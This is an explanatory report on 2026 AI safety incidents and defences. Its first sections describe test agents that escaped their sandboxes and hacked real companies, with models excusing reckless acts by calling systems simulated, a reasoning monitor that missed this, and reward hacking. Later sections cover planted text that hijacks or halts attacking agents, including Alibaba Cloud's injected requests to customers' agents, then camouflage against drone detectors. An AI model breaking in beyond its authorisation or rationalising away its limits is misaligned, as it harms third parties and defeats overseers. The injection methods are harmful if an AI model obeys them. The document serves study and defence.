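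Training may have made the problem worse. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes "this is simulated" during training is usually right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on mock websites by noting that the sites were not real. The same reasoning causes harm on the real internet. This is a distribution shift that occurred without an attacker.

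The failure also recurs across runs. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in all four runs that reached it. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured exercise in simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than in a fixed test, because the program running the simulation was set up to provoke bad behaviour.

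The break-ins have a fairly clear trigger, which is a task that the agent cannot complete by permitted means, combined with uncertainty about what is permitted. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but this average understates the risk when an exercise has become impossible and the agent can reach the internet. OpenAI's models were similarly sensitive to their surroundings, and were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the standing instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

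One of Anthropic's safeguards had the same weakness as the model it monitored. The safeguard, a monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, it flagged about 50%.

### The model or the test?

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It had told the models they had no internet access, and realistic exercises often contain convincing fake companies, so a model could reasonably mistake a real company for part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had decided that it had trusted the models' stated beliefs too much. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

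If the test alone was at fault, a fresh copy of the model should be just as misled by the evidence, clear signs that the situation is real should make the model stop, and other models should do equally badly in its place. Anthropic ran experiments to test versions of all three predictions.

It showed each piece of evidence from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the context. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The research model had weighed the question more carefully, but also showed a gap (66% without the context and 31% during the run).

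Anthropic then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 decided to upload the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The model remarked that the internet might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11% without the added signs, but it went ahead with the upload about 45% of the time either way. It stopped using that route only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

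Other models did better from the same point. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in 100%. But Opus 5 almost never held back when Anthropic put it in the research model's position.

UK AISI's results also suggest that the choice of model mattered. By its figures, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models took none in 44 runs. The runs were not fully independent, since some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. A mistake in the instructions also led agents in some runs to think the task had no permitted solution, but others misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it.

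There is also good evidence that the test setup contributed to the break-ins. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. In replays, it acted against the company's site 69% of the time. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero. When Anthropic gave the research model a way to abandon a broken task, the model used it every time within four turns of losing its target. Clearer limits and a way to abandon broken tasks would probably have prevented several of the break-ins.

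Instructions may become less effective over a long task. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The original run lasted more than 1,800 actions.

All the replays start from a run that had already gone wrong, which may make further misbehaviour more likely. In the full simulations, a model that concludes it is in a simulation is correct. A better experiment would put several models through the same long exercise from the beginning, with and without the faults in the setup, but it is difficult to do this realistically without endangering anyone.

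The most direct evidence about the model comes from its training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, which staff found much more usable and which did only slightly worse on alignment tests. It now considers that choice a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic does not say that competition influenced its choice, but developers compete partly on usability.

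Cutting the internet connection would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, as would a model that checked whether it had permission. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, however, Google does not consider its own incidents misalignment, because Gemini stopped once it recognised what it was doing.

Anthropic's research model also stopped, but possibly by chance. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions had the same, independent chance, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the chances are strongly correlated, it might never stop. Gemini stopped all three times, which is more reassuring than a single case, but it had already entered the companies' systems by then.

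### One contractor, similar training

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the four developers' incidents to a single test scenario, which the company says it fixed before Anthropic's announcement. The incidents should therefore not be counted as four independent findings. Suppose each developer had a 10% chance of a containment fault. All four would fail together 0.01% of the time if the faults were independent, but 10% of the time if the fault came from a contractor they all used.

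Irregular's account is disputed. Anthropic says its first three incidents involved different fictional scenarios, and Irregular's own post mentions "many different incidents by multiple organizations". In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, says that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. Sabin adds that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on how the tests should run, so the fault may not have been Irregular's alone.

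Sharing a contractor cannot explain the Hugging Face or UK AISI incidents. A more general cause may be reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores in ways its developer did not intend. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model. Anthropic then built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that similar training mistakes can produce similar behaviour in rival companies' models.

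Earlier evidence had suggested that the problem was widespread. In May 2026, METR used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Disclosure between competitors

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic's review two days later. On July 27, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. Meta's incident became public about a week later. Meta and Google therefore probably learned of their incidents, or at least the cause, through this chain, although neither company explains in its statements how it found out.

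The warning seems to have spread quickly among rivals but took much longer to reach the public. After The Wall Street Journal reported Google's incidents, Google confirmed them on September 18, about seven weeks after Irregular's notice. Google had not thought it needed to disclose them because the companies had suffered no harm.

Other organisations also looked for similar cases. In an initial scan, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone during its own tests.

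OpenAI's record on disclosure is mixed. It disclosed that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki only after Reuters reported the takeover, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. If OpenAI had warned others in late May, when its staff first saw agents getting online without permission, Anthropic might have started its review two months earlier.

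On September 16, OpenAI published six more incidents and a framework for reporting future ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* gives deadlines of six business days for cases that are ready to publish and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, can take longer, so the deadlines would not necessarily apply to another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. The framework is voluntary, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry has no common standard.

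Publishing a failure embarrasses the developer, though its rivals also benefit from the warning. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious cases, with access to the models and their training data. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that Washington wants to work with China on a system for disclosing serious AI incidents, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*.

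## Attackers whose own AI agents can be tricked

Criminals and states also send AI agents into other people's systems on purpose. On November 24, 2026, the UK's NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), is about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in a network. Security teams originally used these programs to test their own defences, but attackers now combine them with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

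The most prominent framework is ARTEX, which appeared in July 2026. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The agents exploit familiar weaknesses with tools that ordinary attackers also have, but they are faster, cheaper and more thorough. In minutes, an agent can find a forgotten key that people might have overlooked for years. Good security practice would prevent nearly everything the NCSC has seen.

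The number of these attacks is hard to estimate. The security firm Infrawatch counted 8,105 machines running such frameworks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. But honest testers run the same software, and Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* points out that counts like this reveal little about malicious use.

Attackers' agents also make mistakes. The NCSC finds their activity noisy and easy to detect, though future frameworks may be stealthier. In the JadePuffer ransomware attack, an agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. But Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that the agent may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom and apparently didn't encrypt the victim's data in a way that allowed recovery. A victim who paid might not have recovered the data,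 and the attacker might not have received the money.

Defenders can deliberately cause an attacker's AI agent to make mistakes. The agent has the same weakness as an email assistant, because it reads whatever it finds in the same stream of text as its operator's instructions. The defender controls much of what the agent finds.

### What decoys do to an agent

A decoy is a fake server, file or password with no legitimate use, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder. Security teams have long used decoys, also called honeypots or canaries, against human attackers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs tens of thousands of them, including one that imitated a server offering tools to AI agents. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* describes a visitor that used one of the tools to steal bait credentials within 348 milliseconds of reading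 the tools' descriptions. It then took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. AWS is moderately confident that this was an autonomous agent, since a person would have been slower and a fixed script could not have used unfamiliar tools.

An alert is useful only if someone can act on it in time. SecurityBrief UK reported on an early test by Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, in which ten leading models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average. The decoys gave about eight minutes' warning. In an incident Microsoft described in November, an agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for credentials to extracting secrets from a cloud service.

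Defenders therefore want decoys that slow an agent down or stop it. The NCSC recommends decoys partly because they use up an agent's time and its limited number of attempts. Some defenders also plant text that makes the agent halt or reveal itself.

### From Mantis to context bombs

In late 2024, two groups independently proposed planting text for attacking agents to read. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Reworr and Volkov's decoys got agents to reveal themselves, while Pasquini's system, Mantis, got them to sabotage their own attacks. Mantis puts instructions in a decoy service's responses. An agent reads them as it works and may follow them.

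In one mode, Mantis leads the agent to compromise the computer the attacker is using. Pasquini and colleagues now say that such methods are not generally applicable because they can count as hacking back. The computer may also belong to an innocent person whose machine the attacker has taken over.

Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (July 2026) aims only to make the agent stop. A context bomb is a short text on a subject that a model's safeguards are likely to block. The defender stores it as a fake password. When an agent reads the password, the model may refuse to continue, or the company hosting the model may cut it off. The text doesn't have to mention hacking. Text about sensitive biology worked on the two American models, and text about Chinese political topics worked on the Chinese models, which ran on Chinese companies' services. Malware authors had already used a similar trick to make AI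 security scanners refuse to examine their code.

Tracebit tested the method in a mock company AWS account with about 300 resources and ten deliberate attack paths. Each agent started with a low-level login and instructions to cause as much impact as possible without destroying anything. Over 152 runs with five models, agents completed at least one attack path in 91% of runs without a planted text and 15% of runs with one. The share that gained full administrator access fell from 57% to 5%.

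| Model | Measure | Clean account | With planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Full administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | At least one attack path | 90% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Full administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | At least one attack path | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | At least one attack path | 80% | 22% |

Kimi K2.6 was the least affected, but it was also the least able to gain administrator access in the first place. Even when the text did not stop an agent, the agent never completed a path without setting off the decoy's alarm.

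The test was realistic about how much text an agent reads. Text that stops a model in a short conversation mostly fails once the model has read tens of thousands of tokens of other material, so Tracebit discarded most of its candidates. However, nobody had warned the agents about such text or adjusted their software to cope with it. The defences that Nasr and colleagues retested had also looked strong before anyone attacked them adaptively. Tracebit expects attackers to adapt and says the method won't stop all of them.

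### Models with no safeguards to set off

The July study did not include models stripped of their safeguards. Criminals have an obvious reason to prefer such models, and text designed to trigger safeguards may have no effect on them.

In September, Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* reported that the July texts failed against both Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and an abliterated version of it. Because the texts also failed against the ordinary version, abliteration can't explain the failure. In initial tests, a new text stopped both versions. It is a forged instruction to halt, so it doesn't depend on the model having safeguards.

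Removing a model's refusals, known as abliteration, may also make it a worse hacker. Over 82 runs, abliterated versions gained administrator access 2.3% of the time, compared with 20.5% for the original. But Tracebit says it can't attribute the whole gap to abliteration because the setups differed, including in the standing instructions that came with the modified release.

### Protecting users disarms some defenders

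The forged instruction exploits the same weakness as agent hijacking, so training that protects users from hijacking also makes an attacker's agent harder to stop. A model can't easily learn to ignore planted text when it works for an honest user but obey it when it works for an attacker. The text looks much the same in both cases, and attackers often tell their agents that the job is an authorised security test.

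Texts that set off a filter are less affected, since a filter can cut off a model that would have ignored the text. But anyone could put such a text in an email or on a web page to make an honest user's agent stop working. Developers therefore have a reason to make filters harder to set off, which would also weaken context bombs.

For now, making models more resistant to planted text probably does more good than harm. Many attackers use cheap open-weight models, and Kurakin and colleagues found three recent Chinese ones much easier to hijack than Gemini 4 Argon. If Google trains its models to resist planted text, its customers benefit, but criminals running those open-weight models don't. This could change as open-weight models improve, and GLM-5.2 already withstood every public attack in CAISI's test. But defenders also have methods that don't depend on the attacker's agent following planted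 instructions.

### Fake assets without planted instructions

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that surrounds a web application with ordinary fake pages and credentials. Before any attack, two AI agents study the application's source code and write a plan of where an intruder is likely to look. A router monitors each visitor. If a visitor opens a fake page, uses a fake credential or attacks a spot that the plan marked as risky, the router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, so the attack can continue only against the copy.

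ARTEX, running on a DeepSeek model, broke into 20 of 40 applications without this defence and none with it, although only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 new applications, the defence cut ARTEX's successes from 15 to 0. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 26 successes to 5 on the original 40 applications, but Roh and colleagues had developed the decoys against that model on those applications, so the ARTEX results are a better test of the defence.

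ARTEX's attack worked on the copy in about half of the defended runs. ARTEX also reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 runs, which would have given a real operator false information. In five of those 30 runs, it correctly identified one item as a decoy but reported another fake as real.

The router has to identify the attacker before the attack succeeds. Until it does, everything the attacker sends reaches the real application, and an attacker who changes identity is treated as a new visitor.

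Decoys add less when the defender already knows about a weakness and can remove it. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested a small AI agent that tried to export protected records from a server. The agent succeeded in all 20 sessions when the server leaked a real key, and in none when the leak was closed or the real key was replaced with a fake one. The fake key was no better than closing the leak at preventing exports, but it allowed the system to identify the agent and cut it off in 19 of 20 sessions.

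In an earlier trial, an agent ignored decoys that Ghifiardi had placed next to a real leak, because the leak already gave it what it needed. Bait seems to work better where the agent has to look. The models had only 4 and 9.7 billion parameters, so a stronger attacker might behave differently. Even so, the results support the NCSC's advice to deal with familiar weaknesses first. Roh and colleagues' defence is most useful against flaws that the owner doesn't yet know about.

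### Wasting an attacker's time

Other traps are meant to keep an agent busy or mislead it. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay*, a follow-up published in October 2026, covers nine such traps in 773 runs with seven models. Agents achieved at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs with only ordinary decoys present, and in 13 of 70 with all nine traps added.

One trap gave agents encrypted material to crack. It raised GLM-5.3's average time to its first objective from 4 minutes to 31, but the model still got there in all ten runs. The delay helps only if someone uses it to shut the attacker out. Tracebit says that, for six of the models, the traps together made each objective 23 times as expensive. Much of this increase comes from agents reaching fewer objectives, since spending per run rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9.

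OpenAI's Astra was the hardest to deceive. It achieved an objective in eight of ten runs with all nine traps in place, though its average run lasted 81 minutes instead of 9. The other six models succeeded in only five runs combined. Tracebit expects its published research to end up in models' training data soon, which could make the traps less effective.

The strongest models are also becoming better at breaking in. UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised a simulated company network in every completed run, although nobody had planted a route for them to find. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the models' cyber safeguards were off and that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026)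 reports that, in separate research, the security companies Horizon3 and Ensign found that AI models often fall for decoys and are weaker in the later stages of an attack than at breaking in.

### Agents that look for decoys

Attackers can make their agents better at spotting decoys without waiting for better models. *Rouxii* (2026) describes an attacking agent whose instructions include clues for recognising common open-source decoys. The agent identified 979 of 1,008 decoys (97%), compared with 19% for the same agent without the clues. The scoring also counted decoys the agent never reached as misses, so the other 81% did not necessarily fool the agent without the clues. But a few extra instructions evidently made a large difference, at least against decoys whose quirks anyone can study in advance.

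Decoys are still useful against agents that can recognise them. An agent often has to connect to a decoy to examine it, and the connection can raise the alarm. If errors are independent, an agent with a 3% error rate that examines 20 decoys has about a 46% chance of mistaking at least one for a real system (1 − 0.97^20). Roh and colleagues also cite evidence that agents sometimes keep acting on a trap after labelling it as one.

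The agent in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) estimates how likely each machine is to be a decoy, so that it can avoid spending its limited resources on decoys. Defenders can therefore also protect real systems by making them look fake. One of Tracebit's October traps was a false security report that labelled the real targets as decoys. With that report as the only trap, four of the models succeeded in 2 of 40 runs, down from 39 of 40. Some accepted the warning and stopped early, leaving alone systems they could have broken into.

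An attacker therefore has to choose how suspicious to make an agent, because one that is too trusting wastes time on decoys and one that is too suspicious may abandon real targets. Better judgement would reduce both kinds of error, and Astra's results suggest that the strongest models already have some of this judgement.

### Getting an agent to identify itself

Pasquini and colleagues' newer traps are designed to identify the model and software an attacker is using. A decoy server offers valuable keys, but to get them the agent has to name its model, write some text and wait for a slow response. Many agents give their model's name. If one doesn't, its writing style can still identify the model, while the way it handles delays and masked passwords helps to identify the software. Across 15 models, the traps identified the right model at least 90% of the time.

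When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to give a false name, the names they gave became unreliable, but their writing still offered useful clues to which model they ran on. Training a model to ignore planted instructions may not do much to prevent this, since the agent is only filling in a form to get something it needs. Knowing the model could help a defender choose a text to stop the agent, because different texts work on different models.

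### Alibaba Cloud's messages to customers' agents

In December 2026, a developer using Alibaba Cloud found that the company had been asking similar questions of his AI agent. Ordinary queries through the company's official command-line tool were returning errors with instructions addressed to the agent. These instructions requested information that the queries didn't need. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) lists the computer's login name and public IP address, an email address, the agent's name and model, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task and operating instructions.

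The developer sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. His checks suggested that the messages came from Alibaba Cloud's own service. The connection had a valid certificate, and the messages appeared only when a request included the official tool's exact identifier. One other forum user could not reproduce them.

Alibaba Cloud confirmed on December 2 that it had sent the messages as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, after a user's agent made requests at a high rate. It said it would now use such measures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and would no longer deliver them as prompts. The high rate doesn't fully explain what happened, because even a single request could produce the message. An earlier hour of heavy use may have flagged the developer's setup.

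A cloud company can reasonably slow down, block or question a customer it suspects of abuse, but Alibaba Cloud questioned the customer's agent instead, through a channel the agent had good reason to trust. A thief who had taken over that channel could have sent the same message, and the agent could not have reliably told the difference. If agents learned to answer such requests, criminals would send fake ones. The answers would also be commercially useful to a company that sells its own models, although Alibaba Cloud says it would have used them only for security.

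This defence differs from the others partly in its placement. Pasquini and colleagues' traps are also designed to elicit a model's name, but they sit in decoys that customers have no reason to visit, whereas Alibaba Cloud's messages came back in response to ordinary work.

Placement alone can't keep every legitimate agent away from decoys. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent already had the right key but used a fake one it found instead, and the system cut it off. Cut-offs last 15 minutes, which is tolerable for a false alarm. A context bomb that halts a customer's agent would usually be a similar nuisance, though it could be worse if the agent was in the middle of something important.

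Taking private data or running code on someone's computer is harder to undo. A sensible limit might be to plant only text whose effect on an innocent agent would be small and reversible. Mantis's counterattack would exceed that limit, and so would Alibaba Cloud's request, since a customer can't take back data that an agent has already sent.

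## Painted trucks and decoys against AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's attack drones increasingly use AI to find their targets, and Russia has tried to fool the drones with paint, mannequins and inflatable equipment. In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks with black and white stripes began to appear on social media. Russian bloggers described the stripes as a defence against drones such as the Hornet, a cheap American-made model that Ukraine uses against supply trucks far behind the front. Some experts think the paint could work for a while, but nobody appears to have published measurements of its effect.

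### How a drone learns to recognise a truck

An object detector is a program that finds objects in a picture, draws a box around each one, and gives it a label and a confidence score. Developers train it on pictures that people have labelled, and the training software adjusts the network's weights to bring its guesses closer to those labels. Geert De Cubber, an autonomous systems specialist at Belgium's Military Academy, told RFE/RL that the algorithm learns for itself which colours, patterns and textures go with each label.

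Nobody specifies which features the network should use, so it learns whichever ones work on the training pictures. If nearly all the Russian trucks in those pictures are dark green, the network treats dark green paint as evidence that something is a Russian truck.

Suppose a simple detector gives an object 2 points for a truck's outline, 1 for wheels and 1.5 for dark green paint, then subtracts 2. It converts the total, s, into a confidence of 1 / (1 + e^−s) and reports anything above 70%. A green truck has a total of 2.5 and a confidence of 92%. If stripes hide the green, the total falls to 1 and the confidence to 73%, so the detector still reports the truck. If the stripes also break up the outline enough to halve its points, the total falls to 0 and the confidence to 50%, so the detector doesn't report the truck and the drone flies past it. Real networks have millions of weights and no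 separate score for paint, so it is hard to predict without access to the network whether a pattern will push a truck below the threshold.

Ukraine could lower the threshold, but the detector would then report more civilian vehicles. De Cubber says military detectors have to stay narrow for this reason. One trained on military buses, for instance, should not label school buses as military. Being narrow also makes a detector more likely to miss a truck in unfamiliar paint.

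### The striped trucks

*Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes at least two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one of fairly straight stripes and another of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover even the wheels. They resemble the dazzle camouflage that artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed.

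The Hornet is a polystyrene drone that reportedly costs about $6,000. An operator picks a target, which the AI may have pointed out, and the drone dives at it without further help. Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), which draws on a report in The Telegraph, says the targeting system was trained on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. A defence source told Janes (2026) in early September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance.

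Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the pictures the AI learned from. He expects any one pattern to work only briefly, because Ukraine would retrain its detector on thousands of images of painted trucks, Russia would change the pattern, and the cycle would start again. RFE/RL suggests that the swirling design may already be a second round, but Newdick had reported both patterns by June 1, so Russian units may have been trying two ideas at once.

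Others expect little effect. According to SOFX's *Russia Revives WWI-Era Dazzle Camouflage on KamAZ Trucks*, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express points out that image-recognition software doesn't judge distance and movement the way naval gunnery equipment did in 1917. That is a good reason to doubt the comparison with ships, but it doesn't address Humphreys' argument about unfamiliar appearance. A more serious objection is that thermal cameras detect a warm engine whatever colour the bonnet is, and Ukrainian drones reportedly carry both thermal and ordinary cameras. Nick Reynolds, a land warfare researcher quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article, says much depends on how a drone combines the two, and on whether the paint reduces the heat the truck gives off.

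A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed defence technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every strike, although some experts believe the Hornet can find and hit targets on its own. A person can easily see that a striped truck is a truck, so the paint is most likely to help earlier, while the AI is searching. An operator who oversees several drones may never look at a truck that the AI has not flagged.

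If the operator does look, the stripes make the truck more conspicuous. Newdick adds that Ukraine could train drones to search for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

### A laboratory test of camouflage

The closest published measurements come from a Dutch laboratory. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on real photographs of seven of those types with and without camouflage. They measured its performance by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds vehicles, names them correctly and boxes them tightly, and falls when it makes false reports.

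| Test pictures | Trained without camouflage | Training with AI-edited camouflage added |
|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral covers | 75.4 | 70.9 |

Multi-spectral covers, which hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, are the most like paint because they change a vehicle's surface but leave its shape mostly visible. They lowered the detector's score by about 11 points, compared with more than 25 for foliage or netting. This suggests that changing only a vehicle's pattern moderately reduces a detector's performance.

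The comparison with the Russian trucks is loose, however. Zebra stripes have far more contrast than military covers. The test photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground, in which vehicles were easy to find but similar types were hard to tell apart. A drone that only needs to recognise a military truck doesn't have to make such fine distinctions, but its images show less detail because they are taken from farther away.

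Patterns can be more effective at preventing detection if someone designs them against a detector. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which computed patterns on clothing, vehicles or equipment significantly reduced detection under realistic conditions. These patterns are a physical version of the adversarial examples of 2013. Nothing suggests that anyone computed the Russian stripes in this way.

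Stein and colleagues' results also suggest that a pattern might not work for long. They used an image-editing model to add camouflage to ordinary photographs, then trained the detector on a mix of real and edited pictures. This recovered about 44% of the lost score without any real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. Even adding plain black bars at random angles to the training pictures raised the score on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 62.6. Ukraine may therefore be able to generate training pictures from the first few photographs of striped trucks on social media, or prepare for stripes in advance, instead of collecting thousands of real photographs.

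However, the image editor drew multi-spectral covers badly, and training the detector on its pictures made it worse at recognising these covers. Stein and colleagues improved the editor with 14 examples based on real photographs, and the detector's score on the covers rose to as much as 79.8. Edited pictures made up half the training mixture for the version that scored 79.8, and it scored 62.9 on foliage, compared with 68.9 for a version trained with a quarter. Preparing for one disguise can weaken a detector against another, and because the possible patterns are endless, retraining may never provide a lasting defence.

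### Testing a disguise without the enemy's detector

KataGo's attackers could play as many practice games as they liked against a copy of the program. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that Russia has captured a Hornet, but without the software that makes it work. Russia therefore can't simply show the detector pictures of painted trucks and keep the pattern that works best.

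Nick Starck, David Bierbrauer and Paul Maxwell of the US Army Cyber Institute write in an article for the Modern War Institute that an army could also send out different vehicles and watch which ones the enemy's AI responds to. This would be slow and expensive, and the results would be hard to interpret. If a drone doesn't attack a striped truck, its AI may have failed to recognise the truck, or its operator may have preferred another target.

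Even the Russian army may not know whether its paint works. Suppose drones hit plain trucks on 10% of trips and striped trucks on 5%. Russia would need records of roughly 430 trips by each kind of truck to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If Ukraine retrained its detector halfway through, the results would be out of date before they were complete.

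An easier approach is to design a pattern against a different detector and hope that it transfers to the drone's. Suitable detectors are widely available. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a Swedish demonstration in which a drone ran YOLOv8 Nano, a small detector, on a computer that hobbyists can buy. The work on Voronoi patterns tested whether the patterns transferred among four later versions of YOLO. Whether they would also fool a Hornet depends on how similar its detector is to those versions and how much it relies on heat.

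### Tyres, mannequins and inflatable equipment

Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. Around August 2023, car tyres appeared on the wings and bodies of its bombers, probably to confuse missiles and drones that compare the camera's view with a stored image of the target. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Moore's statement supports the idea that tyres can confuse such models, and Newdick treats it as confirmation of the tyres' purpose, but Moore didn't say that any weapon had missed a bomber because of them.

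Stripes and tyres are meant to make a system miss a real target. In November 2026, Russian troops began using mannequins to draw attacks to decoys. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) describes pickup trucks with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns, which imitate the mobile teams that shoot at drones. The trucks stand beside roads where Ukraine has been attacking supply convoys. Russian bloggers say Ukraine is using the Hornet-2 there, a version that can identify targets by itself. UNN says there is no reliable data on whether the mannequins work.

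Retraining may help less against mannequins than against striped trucks. A striped truck looks unlike the trucks in the training pictures, so adding pictures of striped trucks can fix the problem. A good mannequin looks like the soldiers in the training pictures, so a detector can reject it only by noticing something the Russians failed to copy, such as movement or body heat.

It would also be hard to prove that a mannequin had deceived an AI. If a human approves every strike, a mannequin that gets hit has fooled the operator too. If the operator spots the trick, the AI may still have made a mistake and wasted some of the operator's time, but nobody on the ground would see it. Geekweek Interia's *Manekiny zamiast żołnierzy. Rosjanie znaleźli nowy sposób na ukraińskie drony* (2026) describes wasting ammunition as one of the aims, and a mannequin would achieve that equally well whether the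 AI or the operator made the mistake.

*Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that China has also been supplying Russia with growing numbers of inflatable models of military equipment to attract Ukrainian drones. Ukraine began using decoys much earlier in the war. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*, the steel company Metinvest had delivered 250 replica guns and radars by August 2023, and Ukraine's air force commander later said that Russian missiles had hit dummy aircraft and dummy Patriot air-defence systems.

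### Deceiving radar and deceiving people

Some of the most widely used decoys in the war have little to do with AI. Russia sends unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones, made of foam and wood, along with its armed Shahed drones. Each decoy carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back towards their source, so it looks like an armed drone on a radar screen despite its small size. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites reports that decoys have made up half the drones in Russian attacks.

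These decoys exploit the physics of radar and would mislead a human operator as well as a program, so their success is not evidence that AI classifiers are brittle. Their main benefit is economic, since a decoy costs less than $10,000 and a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Ukraine responded with cheaper weapons such as the Sting interceptor drone, which costs about $2,500 and may cost less than the decoy.

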